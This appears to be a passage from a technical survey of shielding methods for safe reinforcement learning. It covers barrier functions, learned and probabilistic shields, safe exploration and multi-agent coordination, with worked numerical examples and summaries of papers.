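Across 13 simulated tasks, the shield with the planner intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and returns were 29% higher. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. Ordinary model predictive shielding kept pushing it back out of the first opening, with about 240 interventions per episode and an average return of −0.9. With the planner, the shield intervened 24 times per episode and the average return was 13.0.

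The planner, which Banerjee and colleagues had not optimised, took 0.4 seconds for each step where the shield intervened. The method also needs a perfect deterministic model, which in these tasks must include how the walls move.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often encode the same knowledge in a control barrier function. This is a function h that assigns a number to every state. States with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, which must not contain any unsafe state. From each of them, there must also be an action that keeps h from falling below zero. In discrete time, where f(x, a) is the state that follows x under action a, a common form of the condition is:

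for every x with h(x) ≥ 0, some action a gives h(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x),

where α is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1.

For the cart, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after braking to a full stop, where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. At 12 metres a second, 19 metres from the wall, h is 19 − 18 = 1. Full braking takes the cart to 8 metres a second at 9 metres, then to 4 metres a second at 3 metres, and h stays at 1, so the cart always has an action that satisfies the condition. Accelerating at 19 metres instead would bring h to 6 − 24.5 = −18.5.

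The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function, because it is also positive in losing states, such as 1 metre from the wall at 12 metres a second. Building a barrier function therefore requires the same knowledge of the dynamics as finding a recovery policy and its invariant set.

A shield based on a barrier function usually replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest action that satisfies the condition. The constant α determines how early the shield intervenes. With α = 1, the cart's shield makes the same decisions as the simulation with hard braking. With α = 0.2, h may fall by at most 20% per step, so the learner's first proposal, which reduces h from 17.5 to 1, would fail the condition.

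Bastani uses a closely related idea to prove that the holding part can keep a pole upright, where the slightest push would otherwise topple it. The proof uses a function V and a limit ε such that, whenever V is below ε, it does not increase under the holding policy. The states where V is below ε therefore form an invariant set, and ε − V is a barrier function for that policy. The proof requires equations of motion in polynomial form. For other systems Bastani uses a polynomial approximation, so the guarantee no longer applies, although Bastani reports that safety holds in practice.

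Banerjee and colleagues note that barrier methods tend to assume smooth dynamics and explicit equations. The simulation in model predictive shielding needs only a program that computes the next state.

### Recovery with learned dynamics

A single simulated path proves little if chance affects the real one. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) adds a random disturbance to every step and acknowledges that it is then impossible, in general, to guarantee safety outright. A later version by Bastani, Li and Xu estimates the risk by simulating many random paths. Their formula requires about 46,000 paths per check to confirm with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

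*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that needs neither this sampling nor an exact simulator. The paper came out in February 2026 and appeared that May in the proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The shield learns the dynamics from the agent's experience with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

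The shield uses these models to predict where the recovery policy would take the system. For each time step, it computes an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability. The learner keeps control only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

The designer still has to supply the safe set, the recovery policy and the invariant set, along with a bound on the disturbances and the amount of sensor noise. Although the shield had to learn the system's dynamics in the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used their knowledge of the simulators' dynamics to work out the recovery policies. They worked out the invariant sets the same way, except in simple navigation tasks where the sets were obvious.

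The guarantee adds up the risks of the individual steps. If the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 98%, and one of 1,000 steps with at least 90%. This bound on the total risk rests on three assumptions about the prediction:

- The dynamics and the recovery policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action can cause only a proportionally small change in the result.
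- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, so that their errors stay within a known multiple of their stated uncertainty. This itself holds only with a certain probability, which limits the overall guarantee.
- The true distribution of future states is close enough to a bell curve for its mean and spread to describe it.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the bell-curve assumption with 5,000 sampled paths per task. It mostly held for the cart and pole. In one task with an obstacle, the samples failed the test at each of the last nine steps of a 20-step prediction. They consider the deviations mostly negligible and suggest that their approximate sampling may have caused some of them. But a bound of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tails of the distribution, where a small deviation can matter a great deal.

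The calibration assumption does not hold at the start of training, when the models have seen little data, and the agent did break the safety rule during this period. The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of a shield with a correct model.

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten test tasks. Among the methods that were also perfectly safe, it had the highest return in five tasks and tied for the highest in two. The comparison included both versions of model predictive shielding, which had exact models and noise-free environments. In a version of the cart-and-pole task that rewarded movement, the shield with a planner had a higher return, 65 against this agent's 31. An algorithm that only penalised violations reached 171, but its safety probability was 81%.

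In the tenth task, a simulated one-legged robot, whose state is described by 11 numbers, had to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stood upright for 1,000 steps and collected the full reward for not falling. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the invariant set was extremely small compared with the robot's normal range of movement, so almost every state counted as unrecoverable. They checked this set with 256 simulated runs for each candidate size, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

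They name larger invariant sets and better recovery policies as open problems for complex robots, and suggest computing the recovery policy during operation when none exists beforehand. The method applies directly to moving obstacles if the designer knows how they move, but Goodall and Belardinelli leave unknown motion to future work.

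## Why prior knowledge is needed, and what can replace part of it

The shields described so far rely on information that the learning agent does not have: a specification, a model of the environment or a trusted recovery policy. An agent normally learns how its environment behaves by trial and error, but it cannot learn about the dangers this way without taking risks.

### The argument for outside knowledge

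Suppose a robot is exploring a building and comes to a door it has never opened. In one version of the building, there is a charging station behind the door. In another, there is an empty lift shaft. The two buildings are otherwise identical. The argument has three premises:

1. The robot must never violate the safety specification, even while it is learning.
2. Two environments can agree on everything the robot has seen so far and differ in whether one untried action is fatal.
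3. Without outside information, the robot's choices depend only on what it has seen.

The third premise implies that the robot opens the door with the same probability in both buildings. If this probability is ever above zero, the robot may fall down the shaft, but if it stays at zero, the robot never finds the charging station. An agent without outside information must therefore either avoid the action forever or risk a violation.

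At the first time step, the agent cannot be sure that even standing still is safe, because it has not tried any action yet. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) accept this limit for their own shields. They write that without knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, nothing can rule out violations during exploration, and that the agent has to experience some violations to acquire that knowledge.

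When an action's outcome is partly random, even many trials do not settle whether it is safe. An action that causes an accident 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that no number of samples alone can prove a transition impossible.

### When the premises do not hold

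The argument is valid, but its premises do not always hold. A violation does no harm in a video game, or when a robot bumps gently into a padded wall, so there is no reason to insist on the first premise in these cases.

Resets make violations less harmful but don't prevent them. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, an agent that falls into a pit returns to the start for a new episode and can then remember the pit. But if a building has 50 lift shafts and a robot can't use what it learns about one to recognise the others, it may have to fall down all 50. If it falls only some of the time, it may need several falls to learn how risky each place is.

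Safety violations in a simulator do no harm, but whoever built the simulator already knew about dangers such as the lift shaft, as with Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes simulators that can start from any chosen state from environments that always start from the same one. A program that can choose the starting state can test a dangerous action any number of times, but when the starting state is fixed, the agent has to travel to the danger and may have an accident on the way.

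The second premise fails if every danger gives a warning. The agents in Tappler and colleagues' grid worlds can sense whether a neighbouring tile contains a pit. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) includes a car-racing task in which the shield is meant to stop the car from leaving the road and spinning indefinitely. The shield tries to prevent the car from driving off the road for several consecutive steps, since this often comes before a spin. An agent can use such warnings only if somebody tells it what they mean or it has already had the accidents they predict.

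The second premise also fails if similar situations are known to have similar outcomes. For a rover on a gentle slope, this may mean that the ground a metre ahead cannot suddenly drop away. This assumption is still prior knowledge, but it is much weaker than a complete model.

### A safe start and a limit on sudden changes

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), uses similarity to explore without violations. It searches for the best setting of a machine or treatment while keeping a measured safety value f(x) above a limit h. The designer supplies at least one setting that is already safe and a number L that limits how fast f can change from one setting to another. If measurements show that f(x) is at least l(x), then a setting x′ is also safe whenever

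l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the settings.

For example, a pump might have numbered settings and a pressure margin that must not fall below zero. At setting 10 the margin is at least 6 units, and it can change by at most 2 units from one setting to the next. Settings 7 to 13 are therefore safe to try. If a test at 13 shows a margin of at least 4, settings 14 and 15 are also safe. If the margin at 15 is zero, the search stops there. Setting 20 may be better, but if 16 to 18 are unsafe, the algorithm cannot safely check.

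Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt calculates l(x) with a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model that Goodall and Belardinelli use to learn a robot's dynamics. With high probability, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and it comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. This guarantee no longer holds if L is too small, and the search stops early if L is too large.

A bad setting in SafeOpt does harm only while it is in use, but a robot can drive into a safe hollow and be unable to get out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause address this problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Their agent visits a new state only if the state's predicted safety value is high enough and there is a safe route there and back. They tested the method on a simulated rover that had to avoid steep slopes on Mars. The rover was not given the locations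 of the slopes, but it was given an exact model of where each action would take it.

### Safety knowledge from people

A person who recognises danger can act as a shield without a written specification. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017). A human watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe. A classifier then learned from these decisions and took over the blocking.

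The human supervised each agent for about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. When they were more complex, it reduced their number, but the agent found situations in which the classifier made mistakes. The agent kept changing its behaviour in pursuit of reward, so the classifier kept facing new examples rather than the fixed set an ordinary classifier faces.

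The rarer catastrophes are, the more human work is needed. If a classifier needs 500 examples of catastrophic actions and one action in 1,000 is catastrophic, somebody has to watch about 500,000 actions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would take too much labour in more difficult environments. The human must also intervene before the agent enters a losing state, because blocking actions after that cannot prevent a catastrophe.

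Another approach infers the constraints from people's behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry assume that the dynamics and the reward are known, and that people are more likely to take routes that offer more reward. Their method then searches for the constraints that best explain the routes people took.

Suppose a shortcut has a reward of −2 and two detours have a reward of −4 each. In Scobee and Sastry's model, the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so a person would take the shortcut about 79% of the time if it were allowed. The probability that ten people would all avoid an allowed shortcut is about 2 in 10 million, so if all ten do avoid it, it is probably forbidden.

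This reasoning works best for dangers that people have a reason to approach. The demonstrations would reveal almost nothing about a pit in an empty corner of the building, because nobody would go there, but an agent with a different task might. The inferred constraints may also include habits unrelated to safety. A shield can enforce these constraints, but it guarantees safety only to the extent that they were inferred correctly.

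### Shields learned from experience

Waga and colleagues' dynamic shielding starts with no model of the environment. It builds one from the agent's experience during training and regularly recomputes the shield. The model is an automaton, built with a modified version of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm for inferring automata from examples.

RPNI first arranges the recorded sequences of actions in a tree. Each node stands for one history, and each branch records an action, the environment's response and whether a violation followed. The algorithm then merges nodes unless a recorded outcome contradicts the merger. Merging lets the shield generalise: if a robot has hit a wall by moving east from one node, and the algorithm merges this node with another, the shield also blocks "east" at the other node, although the robot has never tried it there.

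Early in training, there are few records and so few contradictions to prevent merging. The original algorithm therefore merges nearly all nodes, and one crash might block "east" almost everywhere. To avoid this, Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if the records show the same sufficiently long sequence of actions and outcomes after both. They require a longer sequence when episodes are short, up to five steps in their experiments.

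The standard construction would block any action that the agent has never tried in a given state of the model, because the model contains no safe outcome for it. Waga and colleagues treat such actions as safe, since otherwise the agent could not explore. Their shield therefore lets the robot in the argument above open the door.

The shield gives an absolute guarantee of safety once the learned automaton covers everything the environment can do, but no guarantee before then. Waga and colleagues show that the automaton eventually becomes complete if the agent keeps trying all the actions the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. They assume that the agent's and the environment's moves together fully determine the outcome, and that the shield can observe the environment's move.

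In seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per task and method, dynamic shielding led to the fewest training episodes with violations, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The car-racing task had about 77% fewer such episodes than without a shield. In a five-by-five grid where a second robot moved at random, the average fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

The effect on the final controllers was also mixed. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid with the second robot, that share fell from 80% to 73%, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too far in that task and blocked useful exploration. Computing the shields lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

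Tappler and colleagues' method handles actions with random outcomes. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes, an algorithm called IOAlergia learns a Markov decision process from the records, and a program uses it to compute a new probabilistic shield. This cycle repeats 30 times. IOAlergia also merges the nodes of a tree, but it decides which to merge by using a statistical test to check whether what follows them differs. The designer supplies a function that reduces each state to its safety-relevant features. In the experiments, these were the type of terrain and any neighbouring pits, so experience in one part of the grid could help in another.

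The first shield allows every action. Later training shields treat an action with unknown effects as if it left the situation unchanged. The final shield, used after training, treats every such action as a violation. Tappler and colleagues could not use this stricter rule from the start because it would have stopped the agent from exploring.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grids of three types. On the zigzag grids, where the direct route runs beside pits, agents with and without shields regularly fell in during the early episodes. On medium-sized versions, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. On the largest grid with walls, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000. On the grids with slippery short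 cuts, the shield made almost no difference. The benefit was greatest when the learned model had far fewer states than the grid, so one accident provided information about many places.

### Confidence sets instead of exact probabilities

Neither of these learned shields limits the risk during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain such a limit by collecting data before the agent starts to learn. Their shield uses a set of possible transition probabilities for each action and is designed for the worst member of each set. The result is a robust Markov decision process, which works like a game in which an adversary picks the probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, had assumed that the true probabilities were available, but this shield does not need them.

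The shield gives the agent a budget of risk. At the start, the budget is p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation over the whole run. Before each action, the agent also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. If its current budget is y, an action a is acceptable when

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y for every set of probabilities P that the data allow,

where the sum covers all next states. An unsafe state always costs a budget of 1. Every other state needs at least the risk that the safest policy would run from there in the worst case. The agent may also choose between actions at random, in which case the limit applies to the average.

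This rule can handle Heck and colleagues' example from earlier, where chance sends the agent left or right and the limit on total risk is 50%. Before the random move, the agent can assign a risk budget of 1 to the left side and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5 and is within the limit. The shield then allows the fatal action on the left and blocks it on the right. It can do this without any assumption about what the agent would have done on the other side, because the agent set both budgets in advance.

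Each set of probabilities comes from repeated trials. Suppose a drone flies north beside a building 1,000 times in a simulator and the wind blows it into the wall 50 times. The point estimate of the risk is 5%. For k crashes in N trials, the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from

Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1) to Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k),

where τ is the permitted chance of error and Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. (If k is 0, the lower end is 0, and if k equals N, the upper end is 1.) At the upper end, the chance of seeing 50 crashes or fewer would be only τ/2. At the lower end, the same is true of seeing 50 or more. With τ = 5%, the interval is 3.7% to 6.5%.

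A shield depends on many such intervals, and a single wrong one can make it unsafe. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and all the intervals together should be correct with 95% confidence, τ has to be 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The drone's interval then widens to 2.7% to 8.4%. With 10,000 trials and 500 crashes, it would narrow to 4.2% to 5.9%.

Suppose the limit on the total risk is 6% and flying north is the only dangerous part of the mission. A shield based on the point estimate allows the flight after 1,000 trials. The robust shield has to use a risk of 8.4%, so it lets the drone fly north at most about 72% of the time and requires a harmless route the rest of the time. After 10,000 trials, it allows the flight without restriction. The robust shield is more cautious because a point estimate can be too low by chance. If the true risk were 7%, the drone would have about a 0.6% chance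 of crashing no more than 50 times in 1,000 trials. In a model with 1,000 transitions, at least one error of this relative size is likely.

The intervals do not solve the problem of transitions that have never appeared in the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, an action must lead to the same cell in all of 1,055 trials before the designer can conclude, at the confidence level of the drone example, that it has no other outcome. A dangerous outcome less likely than the minimum could still go unnoticed.

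The guarantee holds only if the sets contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence of, say, 95%. In that case, any policy that obeys the shield has a total violation probability of at most p, both during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the model, the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as data accumulate.

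They compared their shields with one that had the true probabilities and one that used point estimates. The tests covered six environments, including two versions of *Pac-Man*, and used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state:

- With few samples, the sets were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety requirement. This happened in a slippery version of *Pac-Man*.
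- With somewhat more samples, the robust shields met the requirement by a wide margin, but the agent earned less reward than it could have.
- With small and moderate samples, the shield based on point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently exceeded the permitted risk.
- With large samples, the robust shields came close to the one that had the true probabilities.

Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. This is enough data to reveal a shield that often fails, but too little to confirm that a shield stays within a limit as low as the 1% in one environment, so the main evidence for the robust shields' safety is the proof.

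The method needs a great deal of data. The safety model for *Pac-Man* has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples of an action in every state requires about 92 million samples for that action alone. All of these trials take place in the simulator, and many end in a violation. The designer no longer has to know the probabilities, but must have either a simulator in which dangerous actions can be tried or existing records of such actions.

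### A shield that changes during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with environments without such a simulator. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent collects data as it learns, and after every 1,000 episodes a program updates the estimated probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield applies a 5% threshold to each action, looking 100 steps ahead. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

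*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. The first gives a point estimate, and the second gives confidence intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. The third, which is the default, updates intervals gradually as data arrive. Its intervals are usually narrower but carry no statistical guarantee. Hoeffding intervals can be very wide. For the drone with 50 crashes in 1,000 trials and τ = 0.00005, the upper end is about 12%, compared with 8.4% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

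A cautious shield can refuse an action and so prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show it to be safe, as in the argument at the start of this section. To collect such data, the agent ignores the shield at 5% of its steps and chooses at random from all actions. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such choice is over 99%. The training process as a whole therefore has no safety guarantee, even with Hoeffding intervals. When the random choices also had to obey the shield, the agent stopped looking for better routes in two of the five test environments.

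In an environment called "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at every step. An unshielded agent earned a reward of 9.57, but its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the default adaptive shield, the agent took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no violations. The shield's look-ahead had to cover all 100 steps of the road. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the risky road and was exactly as unsafe as without a shield.

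In the "gravity" environment, the agent collects rewards near a body that may pull it in. The figures below describe the final policies, averaged over 100 training runs:

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, default intervals | 8.27 | about 4% |
| Adaptive, Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The only version with statistically valid intervals was perfectly safe, but the agent's total reward was negative. In this environment, each step carries a small penalty and the agent can leave early.

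Point estimates caused a different problem here than in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests. In an environment where the agent has to walk around a predator, the agent with the point-estimate shield hardly left its starting area. The likely reason is that the estimate is initialized as if the agent had already seen every possible outcome nine times. If an action has one harmless and one fatal outcome, its estimated risk after 100 harmless trials is still 9/118, or 7.6%, which is above the threshold. A plain frequency from the same trials would give a risk of zero. Neither estimate includes a measure of its uncertainty.

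More frequent updates did not reliably help. The gravity agent's reward was −2.32 with an update every 250 episodes and 12.92 with an update every 2,000, although the less frequent updates also made 8.2% of episodes unsafe, compared with none. The estimates improved most slowly in an aircraft task, where another plane changed its altitude at random. The final policy in that task was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, despite the 5% threshold for each action. The other four environments had only fixed dangers, which take less data to learn.

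### Remaining drawbacks and a comparison

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists several drawbacks of shielding, some of which learning can ease. The most basic is that every guarantee depends on the model. Confidence sets protect against errors in its probabilities, but not against a missing state or a danger nobody has labelled.

Könighofer and colleagues also note that no shield exists if no action is safe enough, and suggest relaxing the safety requirement where possible. With a learned model, there may be no shield just because there is too little data, as in the slippery version of *Pac-Man*. In that case, more samples can solve the problem without relaxing the requirement.

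They also acknowledge that worst-case models can be overly conservative, and that replacing the agent's actions can slow its exploration. Slower exploration is a bigger problem when the shield is learned, because the shield's model and the agent's policy both depend on the data it provides.

The last drawback is the limited size of the environments these methods can handle. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The largest safety models in the two methods from 2026 are far smaller, with about 5,000 states for the robust shield and about 2,000 for the adaptive one.

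The table compares what each method in this section needs with what it guarantees.

| Method | Unsafe labels | State space | Dynamics | Safe start | Recovery policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A limit on a measured value | All possible settings | Not needed, but a limit on how fast safety can change | Required | Not needed | With high probability, every setting it tries is safe |
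| Safe exploration with a route back | A limit on a measured value | Known | Known exactly | Required | Computed return route | With high probability, the agent stays safe and can always return |
| Human blocking | A person's judgement | Not needed | The person must foresee the danger | Not specified | A safe replacement action | None once the classifier takes over |
| Constraint inference | Inferred from demonstrations | Known | Known, along with the reward | Not needed | None | None, only the most likely constraints |
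| Dynamic shielding | Known rule | Simplified observations | Learned, assumed deterministic | Not needed | None | Safe only once the model is complete |
| Shields from IOAlergia | Known rule | Safety-relevant observations | Learned, with probabilities | Not needed | None | None during training |
| Robust shielding | Known rule | Known safety model | Samples, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Low enough worst-case risk at the start | Computed from the model | With chosen confidence, a limit on total risk during training and use |
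| Adaptive probabilistic shielding | Known unsafe states | Known | Possible transitions known, probabilities learned | Not needed | Least risky actions | None for training as a whole |

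## Why the assumption fails when several agents learn together

The methods in the previous section, including those that learn their models from data, assume that the environment is fixed. For example, a designer can measure how often the wind pushes a drone off course and expect the figure to hold next month. When several agents learn in the same environment, a shield becomes harder to build. The designer may need knowledge that nobody can have yet, or may have the facts but face a calculation that is too large. The agents may also have no agreement about who does what, a problem that more data or a faster computer would not solve.

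### Actions that are safe only in combination

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a very small example in which two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most reward from (1, 0).

Action 1 is safe for either agent if the other chooses action 0, and unsafe if the other also chooses action 1. Its safety therefore depends on both agents' choices, but an action mask has to classify each agent's actions separately.

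Suppose the agents choose simultaneously, without communicating, and each has its own mask. If each mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both masks allow only 0. The agents can then play only (0, 0), which rules out the team's best safe joint action. A centralised shield, which checks both choices together, would allow all three safe joint actions.

A looser rule would let each mask contain every action that appears in at least one safe joint action. Both agents could then choose 1, producing the unsafe joint action (1, 1). *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses an almost identical example to show why shields that each see only part of the state need the stricter rule.

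Separate masks allow every combination of the actions they individually permit. Masks that allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore also allow (1, 1), so they cannot allow exactly the three safe joint actions. One agent can safely have both actions if the other has only 0, but somebody has to decide which agent gets both. The designer knows everything about this example and can solve it by hand, so the only thing missing is coordination. If the second agent promised always to choose 0, the first could choose freely.

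If (0, 0) were also unsafe, the strict masks would be empty, because neither agent would have an action that is safe whatever the other does, even though (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still be safe.

Adalat and colleagues encountered this problem in two of their test environments. In a simulated warehouse, a robot must not keep blocking another robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether the blocking continues depends on both robots' actions in the same step, so in some states the blocking robot has no action that is safe against every move by the carrier. In a routing task, an agent has a reserved route but no action that can keep its teammate off that route. Separate worst-case masks cannot enforce the safety rule in either environment, but a centralised shield can.

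### Other agents that keep learning

In this example, two robots, A and B, share a narrow passage of nine cells, closed at both ends. A works at the west end, near cell 1, and B works at the east end, near cell 9. At each time step, each robot moves one cell or stays where it is. They collide if they end up in the same cell or try to swap places. Each robot has its own shield, which controls only that robot and needs a model of the other.

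The designer could fit the model to the other robot's current behaviour. Suppose the records show A only in cells 1 to 4 and B only in cells 6 to 9. A shield for A that assumes B will stay in cells 6 to 9 lets A enter cell 5, and B's shield likewise lets B enter it. Both models fit every record so far, but if both robots learn that cell 5 contains something useful, they may enter it together and collide. Entering cell 5 corresponds to action 1 in the previous example.

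More records from the same period would not prevent this collision. The confidence sets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues protect against sampling error when all the samples come from one unchanging process. Suppose B had entered cell 5 in 10 of 1,000 recorded steps, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If B later learns to go there in 30% of steps, the interval still describes B's old policy correctly, but A's shield now underestimates the risk many times over. Refitting the shield often shortens the time that it is out of date, but each new shield changes where A goes and therefore what B experiences, so B's policy may change again.

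A worst-case model avoids this problem by assuming that B may do anything its motors permit. The model stays true however B learns, but in this passage it leaves A without a shield. Suppose A is in cell 1 and B is in cell 2. This state is losing, because B can drive into A if A stays, and B may still be in cell 2 if A moves there. The state with A in cell 1 and B in cell 3 is also losing. If A stays, B can move to cell 2, which produces the first losing state, and if A moves to cell 2, B may arrive there at the same moment. Wherever the robots start, B can force A back to the wall or collide with it on the way, so the winning region is empty.

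The result would be different if the west end of the passage opened into a room of at least two by two cells. A could retreat into the room and keep circling out of B's reach. A would be safe, but it might get very little work done.

The result also changes if B never drives into a cell that A occupies. A is then safe whenever it stands still, so every state without a collision belongs to the winning region. A can even move towards B if B is at least three cells away. But this must hold for every policy that B might learn, and observing B's present policy cannot establish that.

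The designer therefore cannot know B's policy when building A's shield, because B has not learned it yet. The designer can make up for this only by restricting what B may learn to do, for example with a shield that stops B from hitting stationary robots.

### Recovery that depends on the others

Standing still works as a recovery policy for A only because B does not drive into it. With heavier vehicles, the others must also react in time. Suppose two cars drive in line at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and both can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Each needs 100 metres to stop. If they brake together, they come to rest 15 metres apart. If the rear car starts to brake one second later, it needs 120 metres but has only 115, so it hits the car in front.

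Brorholt and colleagues study this problem in a line of cars in which each car must keep the gap ahead of it between 0 and 200 metres. When two cars collide, both stop and no longer respond to control. The leading car drives itself and is part of the environment. Of the others, only the last can have a shield that works without a guarantee about another car's behaviour. A car further forward cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it cannot control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues point out that letting a car observe the gap behind it would not help.

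Shields for these cars become possible if each car's shield is built on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. Brorholt and colleagues remark that human drivers reason the same way.

Model predictive shielding has the same difficulty. With several cars, it has to simulate what all of them do under the recovery policy, and the result can't be relied on if one car fails to carry out its part. Brorholt and colleagues describe a multi-agent version by Zhang and others in which only some agents need to switch to the recovery policy at any moment. The shield uses a greedy algorithm to look for a small enough group, but it is centralised.

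An agent can endanger another by leaving its position. In Pressure Plate, one of Adalat and colleagues' environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. If a holder left its plate to return to a place safe for itself, it would shut the runner in. Without a guarantee that the holders will stay on their plates, a conservative mask has to keep the runner out of the doorways.

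Stopping can itself violate the safety rule. In another environment, two trains approach each other on a single track, and the rule forbids deadlock. If both trains stop facing each other, they are undamaged but cannot continue.

The main problem in these cases is a lack of coordination. The designer may know exactly how well each car brakes and still have no assurance that the car behind will brake in time. If the other vehicles' brakes are also unfamiliar, the designer lacks knowledge as well.

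### The number of joint states and actions

An agent on a five-by-five grid has 25 possible positions. It can move in four directions or stay put, so it has 25 × 5 = 125 state–action pairs. Four such agents have 25⁴ = 390,625 joint states and 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, which makes 244,140,625 joint state–action pairs. Each extra agent multiplies the number of pairs by 125.

A program that checks a million pairs per second would need about four minutes to check every pair once for four agents, and almost 1,900 years for eight. The designer might know everything about the robots and lack only computing power, because the same rules of movement apply to each robot and the safety rule fits into one sentence.

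If the model has to be estimated from samples, there would also be too little data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used at most 20,000 samples of each action in each state. At that rate, the four agents would need almost 5 trillion samples.

A good abstraction can make the problem much smaller. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents that move left and right along a row of cells. The shield's model contains only the distance between them. The safety rule forbids a distance of zero and any moves by neighbouring agents that would bring them together. If the agent on the right tries to move left into its stationary neighbour, the shield keeps both agents where they are.

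The same idea works on a grid. Two robots that move at most one cell per step can collide in the next step only if they are no more than two moves apart. There are 13 relative positions within that distance, including the one where both robots are in the same cell, and one more case can cover all larger distances. With 25 joint actions, the table has 14 × 25 = 350 entries, however large the hall is. A table that used absolute positions would have 15,625 entries for two robots on the five-by-five grid. For four identical robots, the shield can apply the same 350-entry table to each of the six pairs.

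This table works because one shield controls all the robots and every robot can stop at once. The combination in which they all stay put is then always available and always safe. Where these conditions do not hold, relative positions may leave out something that matters:

- **Walls.** In the narrow passage with an unrestricted B, a robot with a wall behind it is in a losing state. At the same distance from B, a robot with an open room behind it can escape. The model therefore has to include the robot's place in the building.
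- **Speed.** Brorholt and colleagues' cars cannot stop at once, so each shield uses the speeds of two cars as well as the gap between them. The saving is still large. Because all the cars follow the same rules, they compute one shield and reuse it for nine controlled cars.
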